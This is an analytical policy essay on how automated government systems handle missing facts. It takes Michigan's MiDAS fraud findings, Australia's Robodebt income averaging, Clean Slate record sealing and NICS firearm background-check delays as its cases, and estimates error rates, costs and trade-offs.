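Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, collected benefits in the first half of 2013. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her account and emailed her to check it. She said she never knew about the questionnaire, although she admitted sometimes deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer seeking benefits. A year later the agency found that she had committed fraud and ordered her to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. Her failure to respond strongly suggested that she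 had stopped reading the agency's messages, but it was weak evidence that she had lied in 2013.

Kristen Mendyk's case is less clear. The agency sent questionnaires to her old address, and MiDAS completed the final steps of her cases within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The state then collected nearly $6,000 from her. She conceded that she had reported the wrong wages but said it was a mistake. Later, in bankruptcy proceedings, she signed a consent judgment admitting fraud and agreeing to pay $6,793.70. She may have admitted fraud because it was true or because that was the cheapest way to end the dispute. Either way, MiDAS made the finding without any evidence of her intent.

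Sometimes the agency already held the missing fact, but the software couldn't read it. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, describes a claimant who had faxed in his form. The fax went into FileNet, a document store that MiDAS could not read, and a judge reversed the fraud finding. Another claimant had correctly told the agency that he had quit his job, but his report was apparently lost in the transfer from the old mainframe. Judges were describing these faults in their decisions by April 2014, sixteen months before the agency stopped making fraud findings automatically.

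### How many findings were wrong

*Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (Michigan Building Trades, 2017) reports that the agency examined 22,427 findings in its first review and concluded that 20,965 (93 per cent) were not fraud. Most accounts of MiDAS quote this error rate.

A later and larger review gives a better estimate. The agency examined 62,784 findings that claimants had not appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017). The computer alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85 per cent of those. The computer had started the other 22,589 cases and then referred them to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44 per cent of those. MIRS, a Michigan news service, put the total at 43,928 reversals, about 70 per cent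 of the findings reviewed.

The agency said that in most of these reversals the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. The 85 per cent is therefore an error rate for fraud accusations, and the error rate for overpayments was lower. The difference mattered a great deal to claimants because the penalty was usually most of the bill. In a case with Cahoo's figures, removing the fraud finding would save the claimant $28,380 even if she still owed the $7,095.

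The agency reversed 44 per cent of the fraud findings in which its own staff had taken part, so involving a person did not solve the problem. Staff used the same logic trees as the software and reached the same conclusion when a claimant did not respond. These findings can't be compared directly with the fully automated ones, because the cases that went to investigators may have been different from the start.

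The agency's consultant, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended that an examiner review each decision the system proposed. Under its plan, an examiner who disagreed with the system would need a manager's approval, which gave busy examiners a reason to agree. CSG also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalties were too harsh.

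Published counts of the people affected range from about 3,000 to almost 50,000, mainly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 49,910 people | Everyone the agency accused of fraud in the period, rightly or wrongly |
| About 40,000 people | The agency's earlier estimate of the same group, which many reports give as the number wrongly accused |
| 43,928 findings | Reversals in the final review, where one person could have several |
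| About 34,000 | 85 per cent of the computer-decided findings, which Charette appears to treat as a number of people |
| About 20,000 people | The false accusations that the agency acknowledged after its first review |
| 8,205 people | Those eligible for the state court settlement |
| 3,206 people | Those who claimed a share of it |

### Refunds and lawsuits in Michigan

The penalties were the highest in the country. Charette reports that as the agency collected them, its coffers grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year. In early 2017, the state settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to suspend collection and review the findings. After the final review, the agency began refunding $20.8 million.

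A class action in the state courts produced a further $20 million, which a judge approved in January 2024. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) explains why so few people shared it. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited the case to people whose money the state first took on or after March 9, 2015. That left 8,205 people, of whom 3,206 filed claims. After fees, about $13.2 million remained for them. (A separate $55 million settlement in 2025 concerned repayment demands during the pandemic, as *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2025) explains.)

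Cahoo's own lawsuit was less successful. The plaintiffs alleged that officials had taken people's benefits and property without notice or a hearing, and in 2019 a federal appeals court held that officials should have known this was unlawful. By 2023 only four plaintiffs remained, and the evidence showed that the agency had sent each of them notices and offered an appeal months or years before it took any money. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, reproduced by FindLaw, the same court held that two supervisors were immune because no earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful. The court did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional.

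In *Automated Stategraft*, Kohl, a law professor who represented claimants, writes that the agency still garnishes some people's wages and treats a fraud finding as final if the person missed the 30-day deadline, even if the notice never arrived. Michigan has since cut the maximum penalty from 400 to 100 per cent of the overpayment.

### An average in place of payslips

The missing fact in Robodebt was how much a person had earned in each fortnight. Australian benefits depend on fortnightly income, but the department relied on annual figures from the tax office. It divided the year's income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

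Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and lawfully claims benefit for the other 13, earning nothing. Her income for the year is A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. She truthfully reported no income while on benefit, but the system shows A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of those fortnights.

For example, a simple benefit might pay A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. With no income for 13 fortnights, she was entitled to A$7,800 and received it. With an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, she would have been entitled to only A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total. The system therefore calculates a debt of A$5,200, when she owes nothing.

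Suppose a second person earned A$2,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when he claimed benefit, hid those earnings, and earned nothing for the rest of the year. He was entitled to no benefit and owes the full A$7,800. His annual income is also A$26,000, so averaging gives him the same A$5,200 debt. The honest claimant and the dishonest one can't be told apart by annual income, and averaging gives the wrong debt for both.

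Averaging works only if earnings are steady all year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later public inquiry, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours. They are especially unlikely for students, because the academic year does not match the tax year. He found the method completely inconsistent with social security policy since the 1980s.

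The debts lacked a legal basis for the same reason. A recipient owed a debt only if the department had paid her more than she was entitled to, and her entitlement depended on what she earned in each fortnight. An average could not establish those earnings, and her failure to produce old payslips neither established them nor created a debt.

Payslips or an employer's payroll records would have supplied the missing figures. Before Robodebt, department staff could ask employers for these records when they investigated a mismatch. Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the mismatch themselves. Charette describes letters telling them to prove they had not claimed benefits they didn't deserve. If they could not, the department could use the average. Since the scheme went back to 2010–11, someone who received a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from six years earlier, perhaps from an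 employer that had closed.

Michigan's experience suggests how hard this could be. MiDAS also used averages, spreading a claimant's quarterly wages evenly across the weeks of the quarter, until the US Department of Labor barred using the method to show that someone had worked in a particular week. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017), an interim report on the cases with staff involvement, attributes 72 per cent of reversals to averaging. To settle these cases, the agency asked employers for weekly figures but often had difficulty getting them. A former employee asking for the same records would have had even less leverage.

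### What the Royal Commission found

Heavy public criticism of Robodebt had begun by the end of 2016. Tribunal members rejected income averaging in many individual appeals, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the department kept using it. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income. The next year it reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

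The Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It also said that people "were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the inquiry linked the scheme to at least three known suicides.

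The Commission also found that the software was only part of the failure. The Independent reports that officials went ahead with the scheme although they knew it was unlawful. According to iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims*, the Commission described behaviour by public servants designed to mislead the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme. An escalation rule would have offered little protection in a department whose managers already knew about the problem and chose to continue.

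The government had hoped to recover A$1.7 billion through the scheme, but instead it cancelled or refunded A$1.76 billion of debts. TRT World reports that the scheme recovered A$1.76 billion, but it also puts the repayments in the 2020 settlement at just over A$720 million, so much of the larger figure was probably debt that people had not yet paid.

The 2020 settlement included A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval, with up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and A$60 million for administration. News reports put the total at about A$2.4 billion, but most of that is money the government had no right to claim. The rest was A$587 million in compensation and up to A$73.5 million in costs, not counting what the government spent on running the scheme and on the inquiry. The government also gave up any genuine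 overpayments among the cancelled debts, because it could not tell from averaging which debts were genuine.

### Whether every incomplete case needs a person

Both governments did harm by treating silence or an average as a fact. Michigan could have avoided much of it without sending any more cases to a reviewer. If MiDAS's logic trees had not treated an unanswered questionnaire as evidence of intent, the system would have made no fraud finding in those cases. The state could still have sought repayment where it had good evidence of an overpayment. Since most of the reversals concerned intent, this change would probably have prevented most of the errors.

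It would also have let some dishonest people escape a penalty by ignoring their mail. The agency could have investigated the largest debts, where the penalty was worth the work, and accepted missing some smaller frauds.

A fair rule can still attach consequences to silence. An agency might pause payments to someone who doesn't answer a properly delivered request for information, and resume them when she replies. A pause can cause hardship, but it is easier to undo than a fraud finding, and the agency doesn't have to claim to know why she didn't reply.

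Other gaps needed better data. Moving a faxed form from FileNet into MiDAS did not require a person, nor did sending an employer a standard request for weekly wages. But some cases did need a person to find the facts. In Michigan's interim report, 15 per cent of reversals came after staff contacted the claimant and learned something new. Intent is also hard to judge without asking the person what happened and considering whether to believe the answer.

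These cases provide little evidence about how well automation works when the file is complete. The Michigan review covered people the agency had accused of fraud, and did not measure how often MiDAS was right about other claims. An 85 per cent reversal rate is a strong reason to stop making that kind of finding automatically, but it can't be used to set an escalation threshold for claims with every required fact on file.

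Human review alone also doesn't prevent overpayments. Since August 2015, only trained staff have made fraud findings in Michigan, and state law now forbids basing one solely on a mismatch found by a computer. Yet Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that a later audit found more than $245 million in potentially improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or in nursing homes. Software is good at matching claims against death and prison records, but somebody should check the match before accusing anyone.

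Removing human fact-finding saved less work than it appeared to, because much of that work moved to the appeals system. The appeals backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), and claimants took time off work to attend hearings. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that judges upheld only 8 per cent of appealed fraud findings. Judges were therefore finding facts that a clerk could often have found with a phone call, and they did so only for claimants who knew how to appeal.

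A rough calculation suggests that both governments could have afforded to do this work first. Michigan made about 68,000 fraud findings in 22 months, counting those that claimants appealed. If staff had spent five hours on each, the agency would have needed about 100 full-time workers, a quarter of the number it cut. In Australia, five hours on each of 440,000 people at A$100 an hour would have cost A$220 million, about 13 per cent of the expected A$1.7 billion in savings. The hours and the wage are assumptions. Proper checks would also have recovered far less than A$1.7 billion if many of the debts were false. Checking payslips for a few thousand people before sending any letters would have shown the government how much people owed.

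## Sealing criminal records automatically when court data are incomplete

When record-sealing software in the United States lacks a fact, it usually does nothing, whereas the software in Michigan and Australia demanded money from people. Doing nothing can still harm people who are legally entitled to have certain records hidden, because a record stays public until somebody acts on it. Until then, an employer can read about a charge that employers legally should not see.

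### What the laws require

Most US states let people ask a court to clear some criminal records, but few do. Prescott and Starr found that 6.5 per cent of eligible people in Michigan obtained clearance within five years. Chien (2025), in *Clean Slate, Dirty Data*, attributes this to low awareness, complicated procedures and filing costs.

"Clean Slate" laws require the state to find eligible records and clear them without a petition. Pennsylvania passed an early and influential one in 2018. Chen, Lageson and Adams, in *Algorithmic Justice*, count 27 states with at least one automatic clearing provision. Laws in 13 states and the District of Columbia meet the national campaign's fuller criteria, which include clearing both arrests and misdemeanour convictions.

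Sealing hides a record from the public but leaves it open to police, courts and some licensing bodies, while expungement, in the strict sense, destroys it. States use the words loosely, and in Utah both mean hiding the record. A sealed record can still appear on the FBI check that a teacher in Pennsylvania needs for her job. If the software makes a mistake, an office can reopen a record it sealed wrongly but can't restore one it destroyed.

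### From a court file to a sealed record

Suppose police in Pennsylvania arrested a woman in 2003 and charged her with disorderly conduct. To decide whether to seal the charge, a program first has to link the records about her. Roberts, Lissy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Technical and Operational Challenges of Implementing Clean Slate* that this is hard because courts organise records by case, so she may appear under several spellings of her name. The state's criminal history repository organises records by person and relies on fingerprints. A tracking number issued at arrest links the two sets of records. If it is missing, the program has to match her name and date of birth, and a typing error can prevent a match.

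The program then reads the disposition (the recorded outcome of the charge) and the grade of the offence. Under the Pennsylvania rules in force when Roberts and colleagues wrote, a charge that ended without a conviction qualified for sealing after 30 days. A conviction for a summary offence, the lowest grade, qualified after ten years. Many misdemeanour convictions also qualified after ten years if the person had no further convictions in that time. The program also had to check for unpaid restitution and excluded offences, such as felonies and sex crimes.

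Pennsylvania's court administration compiles a monthly list of cases eligible for sealing, as Roberts and colleagues describe in a companion volume of state profiles. The State Police check the misdemeanour convictions on the list against their own files. They send back one list of cases they consider ineligible and another of cases they cannot match to a person. The cases they consider ineligible are left off later monthly lists, so the person has to petition for sealing. For the remaining cases, a judge may look through a report that lists each case before signing an order that covers a whole batch. The courts and the State Police then hide the records.

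The State Police agreed in advance to let the courts seal non-convictions and summary convictions without this check. By October 2021, the state had automatically sealed about 37.3 million of these records, compared with 106,444 misdemeanour convictions. It therefore kept the second check for a tiny share of records, where a mistake was likely to matter more, which is roughly consistent with the threshold calculation.

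Setting up the system cost the two agencies a little over $4 million, or about 11 cents for each record sealed by that date. The figure is low partly because Pennsylvania already had statewide court databases. It also appears to leave out the work of local courts, which had to compare paper files with the electronic ones before showing them to the public.

### When the outcome is missing

Roberts and colleagues report that state repositories held a final disposition for only 68 per cent of arrests at the end of 2018. The share was 50 per cent or less in eight states and over 90 per cent in ten. Some of the missing cases were still in progress. In others, a prosecutor had dropped the case before it reached a court and never told the repository, so the arrest looked permanently open. These gaps also complicate background checks on gun buyers.

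Pennsylvania usually took no action when a charge's disposition was missing. For *Criminal Justice Record Clearing*, Greiner, Stubenberg and Danser collected court records from four western counties in early 2022, more than two years after automatic sealing began. They found over 100,000 charges with no disposition in cases marked as closed. Nearly all dated from before 2007, when the counties were moving to a shared database. The courts appear to have decided that they lacked authority to seal charges like these, so the charges stayed online.

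A state courts administrator told Chen and colleagues that some Pennsylvania counties instead went back to the paper files and filled in the outcomes. Whether the woman charged in 2003 got her record sealed could therefore depend on which county had charged her.

Utah involves people at two points. The courts send a list of eligible cases to prosecutors, who have a set time to object before a judge signs the orders. The orders then go to the state's Bureau of Criminal Identification, where a program tries to match each one to a person and an incident. An official there told Chen and colleagues that only about 14 or 15 per cent matched automatically, so staff had to research the rest by hand.

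A California county official said that a program decides which cases are eligible and that most of them then need some manual work. Staff may have to pull the physical file.

Prosecutors in Utah and the State Police in Pennsylvania review a list of records that software has selected for sealing. They can remove cases that don't belong on the list, which protects the public from wrongful sealing, but they won't see eligible cases that the software left off, such as those with a blank disposition.

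A blank disposition doesn't always require manual research, because the legal answer is sometimes the same whatever the disposition was. The woman qualified for sealing almost at once if the court dismissed her disorderly conduct charge, and after ten years if it convicted her. If she has no other convictions and owes no restitution, the state should now seal the charge either way. Because the answer no longer depends on the disposition, it isn't a missing fact in the sense used here, even though her file lacks it.

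A program could check whether a record would qualify for sealing both with and without a conviction, and seal it if the answer was yes in both cases. Nearly all the charges with no recorded outcome in the four counties were at least 15 years old by 2022, so this might have settled many of the minor ones. It would not help with a felony charge, because a conviction would have to stay public. A court might also refuse to sign an order without a recorded outcome, even if the outcome would make no difference.

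Sometimes the outcome was on file in a form that the software apparently failed to recognise. Greiner and colleagues found about 200,000 charges that seemed eligible for sealing but were still online. The most common non-conviction label among them was "Quashed, Dismissed, Demurrer Sustained", which appears only in cases from before 2006. If the label was the only obstacle, someone could have added it to the program's list once instead of researching each case.

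### The work behind automatic relief

Chen and colleagues call the clearance of a record "automatic" if the state starts the process and "automated" if software carries it out. Between 2021 and 2024, they interviewed 69 officials, advocates and other people involved in the first four states they studied (Pennsylvania, Utah, California and New Jersey). They later did follow-up interviews and added five more states. They conclude that manual work is unavoidable when a law requires more than the state's data and computers can deliver.

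In Utah, some of the work arose because the court orders lacked some of the information the bureau needed. Staff had to track it down, check state and FBI records, and notify the local police. Many local agencies then had to clear their own copies by hand, and a court official said the volume of orders was overwhelming them. The bureau had only just hired more staff, and each new employee needed at least six months of training.

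These accounts are good evidence of where the work comes from. They are less reliable on how much there is, because the 14 or 15 per cent figure is one official's estimate and the matching may have improved since.

Utah estimated that 200,000 people had an eligible case when the scheme began and that 20,000 more would qualify each year, according to Roberts and colleagues. If each person had one order, 85 per cent of orders needed research, and the research took half an hour per order, the initial backlog would take 85,000 hours, or about 47 people working for a year. Each year's new cases would need fewer than five people. The half hour is a guess, and many people have several cases, but changing these assumptions would still leave the backlog at about ten times the annual work. A state could hire temporary staff to clear the backlog, although six months of training makes them expensive.

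In 2024, Utah's legislature paused the scheme so the state could work through the backlog. Connecticut also fell behind. Chien cites reports from March 2024 that about 13,600 people there had benefited, rather than the expected 80,000. The state blamed outdated technology and unresolved legal questions, and hired a contractor that autumn. A pause or delay gives staff more time, but the records of people who already qualify stay public for longer.

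### What each error costs

If the state leaves an eligible record public, the person may lose a job or a flat without learning why, and is unlikely to complain. Pennsylvania doesn't tell people when it seals their records, partly because it may not have a current address and a letter could reveal the record to somebody else. In a survey Chien cites of 800 people with records in Pennsylvania, Utah and Michigan, more than half in each state had not heard of the sealing law. Failing to seal an eligible record is a statutory error, like reinstating a licence late, but the person gets no refusal letter to appeal.

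The harm is hard to measure. Prescott and Starr found that wages rose by 22 per cent within a year of expungement, but these people had chosen to petition and may have been unusually determined to find better work. Automatic sealing also reaches people who don't know about it and may still avoid jobs that ask for a background check. Chen and colleagues suggest that poor implementation and low awareness help explain why researchers have not observed clearer benefits.

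Wrongly sealing a record hides information that the legislature wanted employers and landlords to see. An employer might hire someone for a job involving money without learning of a recent theft conviction. Police and courts can still see a sealed record, and the office can unseal it when it discovers the mistake. Strict expungement destroys the record, so the office can't undo a mistake, and a state that uses it has good reason to demand more certainty before acting.

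None of these studies reports how many records were wrongly sealed. Pennsylvania does not give researchers access to sealed files, so outsiders can check for records that should have been sealed but not for records sealed by mistake. The state could check for those mistakes itself by reviewing a random sample of the records it has sealed. Private background checks are weak evidence of sealing mistakes because private companies miss records for many reasons. In a study of 101 people that Chien mentions, about nine in ten had a private check that omitted something from their state record.

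Leaving a doubtful record public therefore avoids the risk of wrongly sealing it, but risks denying sealing to someone who is eligible. If wrongly sealing a record does four times as much harm as wrongly leaving it public, and nobody can review the case, sealing does less expected harm whenever the record is more than 80 per cent likely to be eligible. As in the driver's case, such a probability can't replace a finding that the law requires, but it is a reason to look for the missing case outcome, starting with people whose records are most likely to be eligible.

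### How many eligible records the states clear

Chien tested whether records that should have been hidden still appeared on background checks. A credit reporting company gave her about 200,000 anonymous checks from across the country, mostly on people applying for gig work. The checks were from 2017 to mid-2018 and the first half of 2021. She chose five states that automatically sealed non-convictions and had enough data, translated each state's law into rules a computer could apply, and counted the checks that showed a record the law had restricted.

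On average, 2 per cent of checks in the five states with such laws showed a record of this kind. The rate was 0.1 per cent in South Carolina, 1.3 in Connecticut, 1.6 in New York, 2.2 in Pennsylvania and 5.3 in Nebraska. In six states without such laws, the rate was about 36 per cent (34.7 per cent in the paper's statistical note).

Neither figure shows how many eligible records the states missed. Many people in the sample had no eligible record, so a state could miss a large share of eligible records and still have a low percentage. The comparison with other states also overstates the laws' effect. Pennsylvania's rate was already only 7.2 per cent before its law took effect, and Nebraska's was 16 per cent, so something other than the new laws must explain much of the gap from 36 per cent.

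The change within each state is more informative. Pennsylvania's rate fell from 7.2 to 2.1 per cent, or about 29 per cent of its original level. Nebraska's fell from 16 to 5.3 per cent, or about 33 per cent of its original level. From this, Chien estimates that the two states cleared about two-thirds or more of eligible records. This is far more than petitions clear, but up to a third of the records covered by these laws may have stayed visible.

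The estimate assumes that the people checked before and after each law were similar. Chien had data from only one company, and gig workers may differ from other people with records. She could not model every narrow exclusion in the laws, so some apparent failures may have been lawful. She studied only non-convictions, which have simpler rules than convictions and should be easier to clear. The audit could not detect wrongful sealing.

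The checks also could not show whether the state or the company was at fault. To find out, Chien went back to 400 Pennsylvania court records that Greiner and colleagues had found online when they should have been sealed. Between July and September 2024, more than two years after the researchers first found them, 48 per cent were still online. This shows that the courts were responsible for some of the errors. The figure isn't the state's overall failure rate, because every record in the sample was a known failure.

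South Carolina's rate may be low because its local summary courts can clear their own non-convictions without an order from a higher court. The local court already knows how the case ended and whom it concerned, so it doesn't have to reconstruct either fact years later. Chien also found South Carolina's recorded outcomes more uniform than those elsewhere. Five states are too few to prove that the procedure explains the difference, but clearing a non-conviction as soon as the case ends would avoid much of the matching that Utah's staff do.

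Much of this research is connected to the campaign for Clean Slate laws. The Clean Slate Initiative gave Chien a grant, and Roberts and colleagues prepared their reports for it. The Initiative's *Unlocking the Full Promise of Clean Slate* says the group also funded interviews by Lageson, Adams and Chen with 105 people eligible for sealing. The studies report many failures, so there is no obvious sign of bias, but a review by a state auditor with access to sealed records would be more convincing.

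### Writing rules that the data can answer

A legislature can avoid some problems with missing data by not making eligibility depend on facts that court records often lack. Greiner and colleagues argue that intricate eligibility rules probably caused mistakes in Pennsylvania and certainly made the results harder to audit. Many of these rules date from the petition system, in which the applicant had to supply the evidence.

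A statute might clear a misdemeanour "seven years after the person completes the sentence". To apply this waiting period, a program needs the date on which the person left jail or finished probation. Roberts and colleagues found that courts and repositories often lack release dates or cannot connect them to a particular case. Michigan instead counts the seven years for misdemeanours from the date of sentencing, which courts generally have on file.

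Counting from the sentencing date is simpler, but it ignores time spent in jail. If a judge fines one person and jails another for eleven months on the same day, both qualify seven years later, although the second has spent almost a year less at liberty without reoffending. That difference seems small for a misdemeanour. It would be much larger for a serious felony, because someone with a long prison sentence could qualify soon after release, or even before it. Michigan's waiting period for felonies runs for ten years from release, so the state still needs the release date, which is harder to establish.

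Colorado, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Utah have made a bigger concession by checking only for later charges within the state. A national check would require the person's consent, fingerprints and a fee, which would defeat the purpose of acting without a petition. But 20 to 25 per cent of people with criminal records have them in more than one state, according to research that Roberts and colleagues cite. Some people will have a record sealed in Pennsylvania despite a recent conviction in Ohio. If the law considers only Pennsylvania records, sealing in these cases is legal, though some voters might think the law too lenient.

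The legislature should decide whether to drop the out-of-state check. If a programmer drops it because the data are inconvenient, the software breaks the law, even though the same software would comply if the legislature had removed the requirement after a public debate.

A legislature could deal with missing dispositions in the same way, for instance by requiring courts to seal any charge in a closed case that is more than ten years old and has no recorded conviction. This differs from Michigan's treatment of unanswered questionnaires as fraud, because sealing would not require a known outcome and the court would not have to claim that the person was acquitted. The rule would hide some convictions that were lost from the records when courts changed databases. Leaving out felony charges would keep the most serious of those convictions public, but people wrongly charged with a felony decades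 ago would still need someone to find the paper file.

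## Firearm background checks: human review with a legal deadline

A person buying a gun from a licensed American dealer usually waits no more than three business days. If an examiner looking for a missing court outcome hasn't answered by then, federal law lets the dealer complete the sale. A person owed a sealed record in Pennsylvania or Utah may wait years for someone to find the same kind of missing outcome.

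The check runs through the National Instant Criminal Background Check System, or NICS, which Congress required in the Brady Act of 1993 and the FBI has run since 1998. The FBI (2026) reports in its budget request to Congress that it processed 27.1 million NICS transactions in fiscal year 2025.

### Proceed, deny or delay

The Department of Justice's *Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022 and Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2022* (2024), a proposed rule, describes how a check works. The dealer submits the buyer's name, sex, race, date of birth and state of residence. NICS then searches three databases, which hold warrants and protection orders, criminal histories, and a list of people whom government agencies have reported as barred from having guns. The search takes seconds. If it finds no match, the dealer gets the answer "proceed". If it finds a record showing that the law bars the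 buyer, the answer is "denied". If it finds a match but no such record, the answer is "delayed", and FBI staff research the case.

Suppose a 45-year-old man tries to buy a hunting rifle on a Monday, and the search finds a felony arrest from 1999 with no disposition. He generally may not have a gun if the court convicted him, but the arrest is no obstacle if the court dismissed the charge, so an examiner has to ask the court what happened. The examiner can't use the age of the case to decide, as is sometimes possible in record sealing, because the federal ban on gun ownership after a felony conviction doesn't expire after ten years.

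If the FBI hasn't answered by the end of Thursday, the dealer may hand over the rifle on Friday, even though the FBI has not found the buyer eligible. NICS lists the check as "open", and it is still a crime to sell to him if the dealer knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, that he is barred. The deadline removes one legal obstacle to the sale without deciding whether he is eligible. The system therefore avoids recording a determination it can't support, but in practice the buyer can take the rifle home even if he is barred.

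When the examiner runs out of time, the decision passes to the dealer, who doesn't have to sell. Some dealers wait a week or 30 days, and some never sell without a "proceed", according to *Fast Facts* (2021) from NSSF, the firearm industry's trade association. But the dealer knows less about the case than the examiner does, because the dealer sees only that the check is open and has no access to the research on the 1999 arrest.

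The FBI keeps working on the check after the deadline. If it learns that the man was convicted, it asks the dealer whether the sale went ahead. If so, it refers the case to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), whose agents are supposed to find the buyer and retrieve the gun. That is harder than correcting a wrong entry on a driving record, which an office can do at a keyboard.

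Nineteen states run some or all of these checks themselves. The Oregon State Police must decide immediately when they can. If they can't decide within 30 minutes, they must tell the dealer and estimate when they will finish. This rule doesn't speed up the check, but it gives the buyer information that the driver in Wisconsin never got. Staff mark harder cases "pended" while they request records from other agencies. After three business days the dealer may deliver the gun, as under federal law. Some other states extend the three-day wait, according to a Department of Justice report on denials in 2023.

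### How many checks miss the deadline

Software settles most checks without any research. *More than 90 percent of FBI background checks are completed immediately*, from the gun-control group Everytown, takes its figure from the FBI's report for 2022. The rate has probably changed little since 2010, when it was 91.29 per cent according to the Office of Justice Programs' *National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) Operations*.

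Some of the remaining checks run past the deadline. In 2020 and 2021 together, 1,002,274 checks took longer than three business days, according to NBC News' *The FBI didn’t finish over 1 million gun background checks in time*. That was 4.2 per cent of the total, the highest share since at least 2014. The FBI eventually completed about a quarter of them, and found that 11,564 people had bought guns that the law barred them from having.

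The figures for individual earlier years are lower. In 2017, the FBI had not resolved 310,232 checks after three business days, and it referred 6,004 cases to ATF for firearm retrieval. For 2019, *Promulgate a regulation requiring maintenance of all incomplete background check records* (2020), by Giffords, another gun-control group, reports 261,312 unresolved checks, and NSSF reports 2,898 referrals.

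Between 2017 and 2019, unresolved checks fell by about a sixth and referrals by about half. Fewer barred people may have tried to buy guns, more dealers may have chosen to wait, or the FBI may have finished fewer of its late checks. A referral happens only when an examiner completes the research, so an understaffed FBI would find fewer wrongful sales even if more occurred.

### What the referrals can show

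NSSF points out that the 2,898 referrals in 2019 amounted to 0.01 per cent of all NICS checks. The percentage is correct, but more than nine in ten of those checks probably never involved a delay, so it is a poor measure of the risk of letting a sale go ahead when the FBI has been unable to finish the check.

The late checks that the FBI finished are a better starting point. They made up about a quarter of the 1,002,274, or roughly 250,000, and the 11,564 barred buyers counted were 4.6 per cent of them. The true share must be at least this high, because the count leaves out barred buyers whose dealers had refused to sell before the answer came. The Bureau of Justice Statistics reports that federal, state and local agencies denied 1.7 per cent of applications in 2021. Buyers whose late checks the FBI finished were therefore more likely than the average applicant to be barred, though at least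 nine in ten may still have been lawful buyers.

Nobody knows the share among the other 750,000. The table shows how much the total depends on it.

| Assumed share of unfinished checks in which a barred buyer got a gun | Total sales to barred buyers, 2020–21 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 11,564 |
| 1% | about 19,000 |
| 4.6%, as in the finished checks | about 46,000 |
| 10% | about 87,000 |

One reason to expect the share to be lower than 4.6 per cent is that an examiner can deny a sale after confirming one disqualifying record, but must rule out every possible one to approve it. If the man with the 1999 arrest had three other arrests in three counties, one reply reporting a felony conviction would finish his check, but three replies reporting dismissals would not. Barred buyers may therefore be more common among finished checks than unfinished ones.

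The bias could also run the other way. Courts with good electronic records answer quickly, and if the slow courts are in places with more serious crime, the unfinished checks may be the riskier ones. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without fully researching a sample of the unfinished checks.

Citing FBI data for 2019, NSSF also states that only 0.7 per cent of delayed transactions are never resolved after nearly three months of research. This is hard to reconcile with the FBI finishing only a quarter of its late checks in the next two years. If the 2,898 referrals were 0.01 per cent of all checks, there were roughly 29 million checks in 2019, and 0.7 per cent of 29 million is about 200,000. That is close to three-quarters of the 261,312 checks that were late that year. NSSF therefore seems to have described a share of all checks as a share of delayed ones.

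Alternatively, the FBI may have done far better in 2019. If a tenth of the 29 million checks were delayed and 0.7 per cent of those went unresolved, the FBI would have finished more than 90 per cent of late checks, leaving about 20,000. The sharp rise in gun sales in 2020 could explain some decline, but a fall from over 90 per cent to about 25 per cent seems too large.

### The dispute over the default outcome

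Gun-control groups want the sale to wait until the FBI has an answer. They often call the present rule the "Charleston loophole", after the 2015 murder of worshippers at a Charleston church. The killer bought his gun after the FBI failed to finish his check in time, according to the policy website PolicyRisk. These groups can reasonably say that a stricter rule would not affect the great majority of buyers, since most checks take seconds.

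Gun-rights and industry groups reply that most delayed buyers are lawful and shouldn't have to wait because government records are poor. The man with the 1999 arrest can't make a court answer its letters. If the court has lost the file, he might wait forever under the stricter rule, although he may never have been convicted of anything. Even a few weeks could matter to someone buying a gun because a former partner has threatened them.

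The finished checks support the claim that most delayed buyers are lawful, but which default is better also depends on how bad each error is. Suppose the only choices were to allow every late sale or to block every one. If 4.6 per cent of the buyers were barred, blocking would do less harm only if selling to one barred buyer was more than about 21 times as bad as wrongly blocking one lawful buyer. If every unfinished check concerned a lawful buyer, the barred share would be 1.15 per cent, and selling to a barred buyer would have to be more than 86 times as bad.

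Reasonable people could put the ratio above or below those numbers. A shooting is far worse than a cancelled purchase, but most barred buyers never shoot anyone, so the average harm of selling to one of them reflects many harmless sales and a few terrible ones. The harm of blocking a sale also varies, from a missed hunting trip to a person left without protection.

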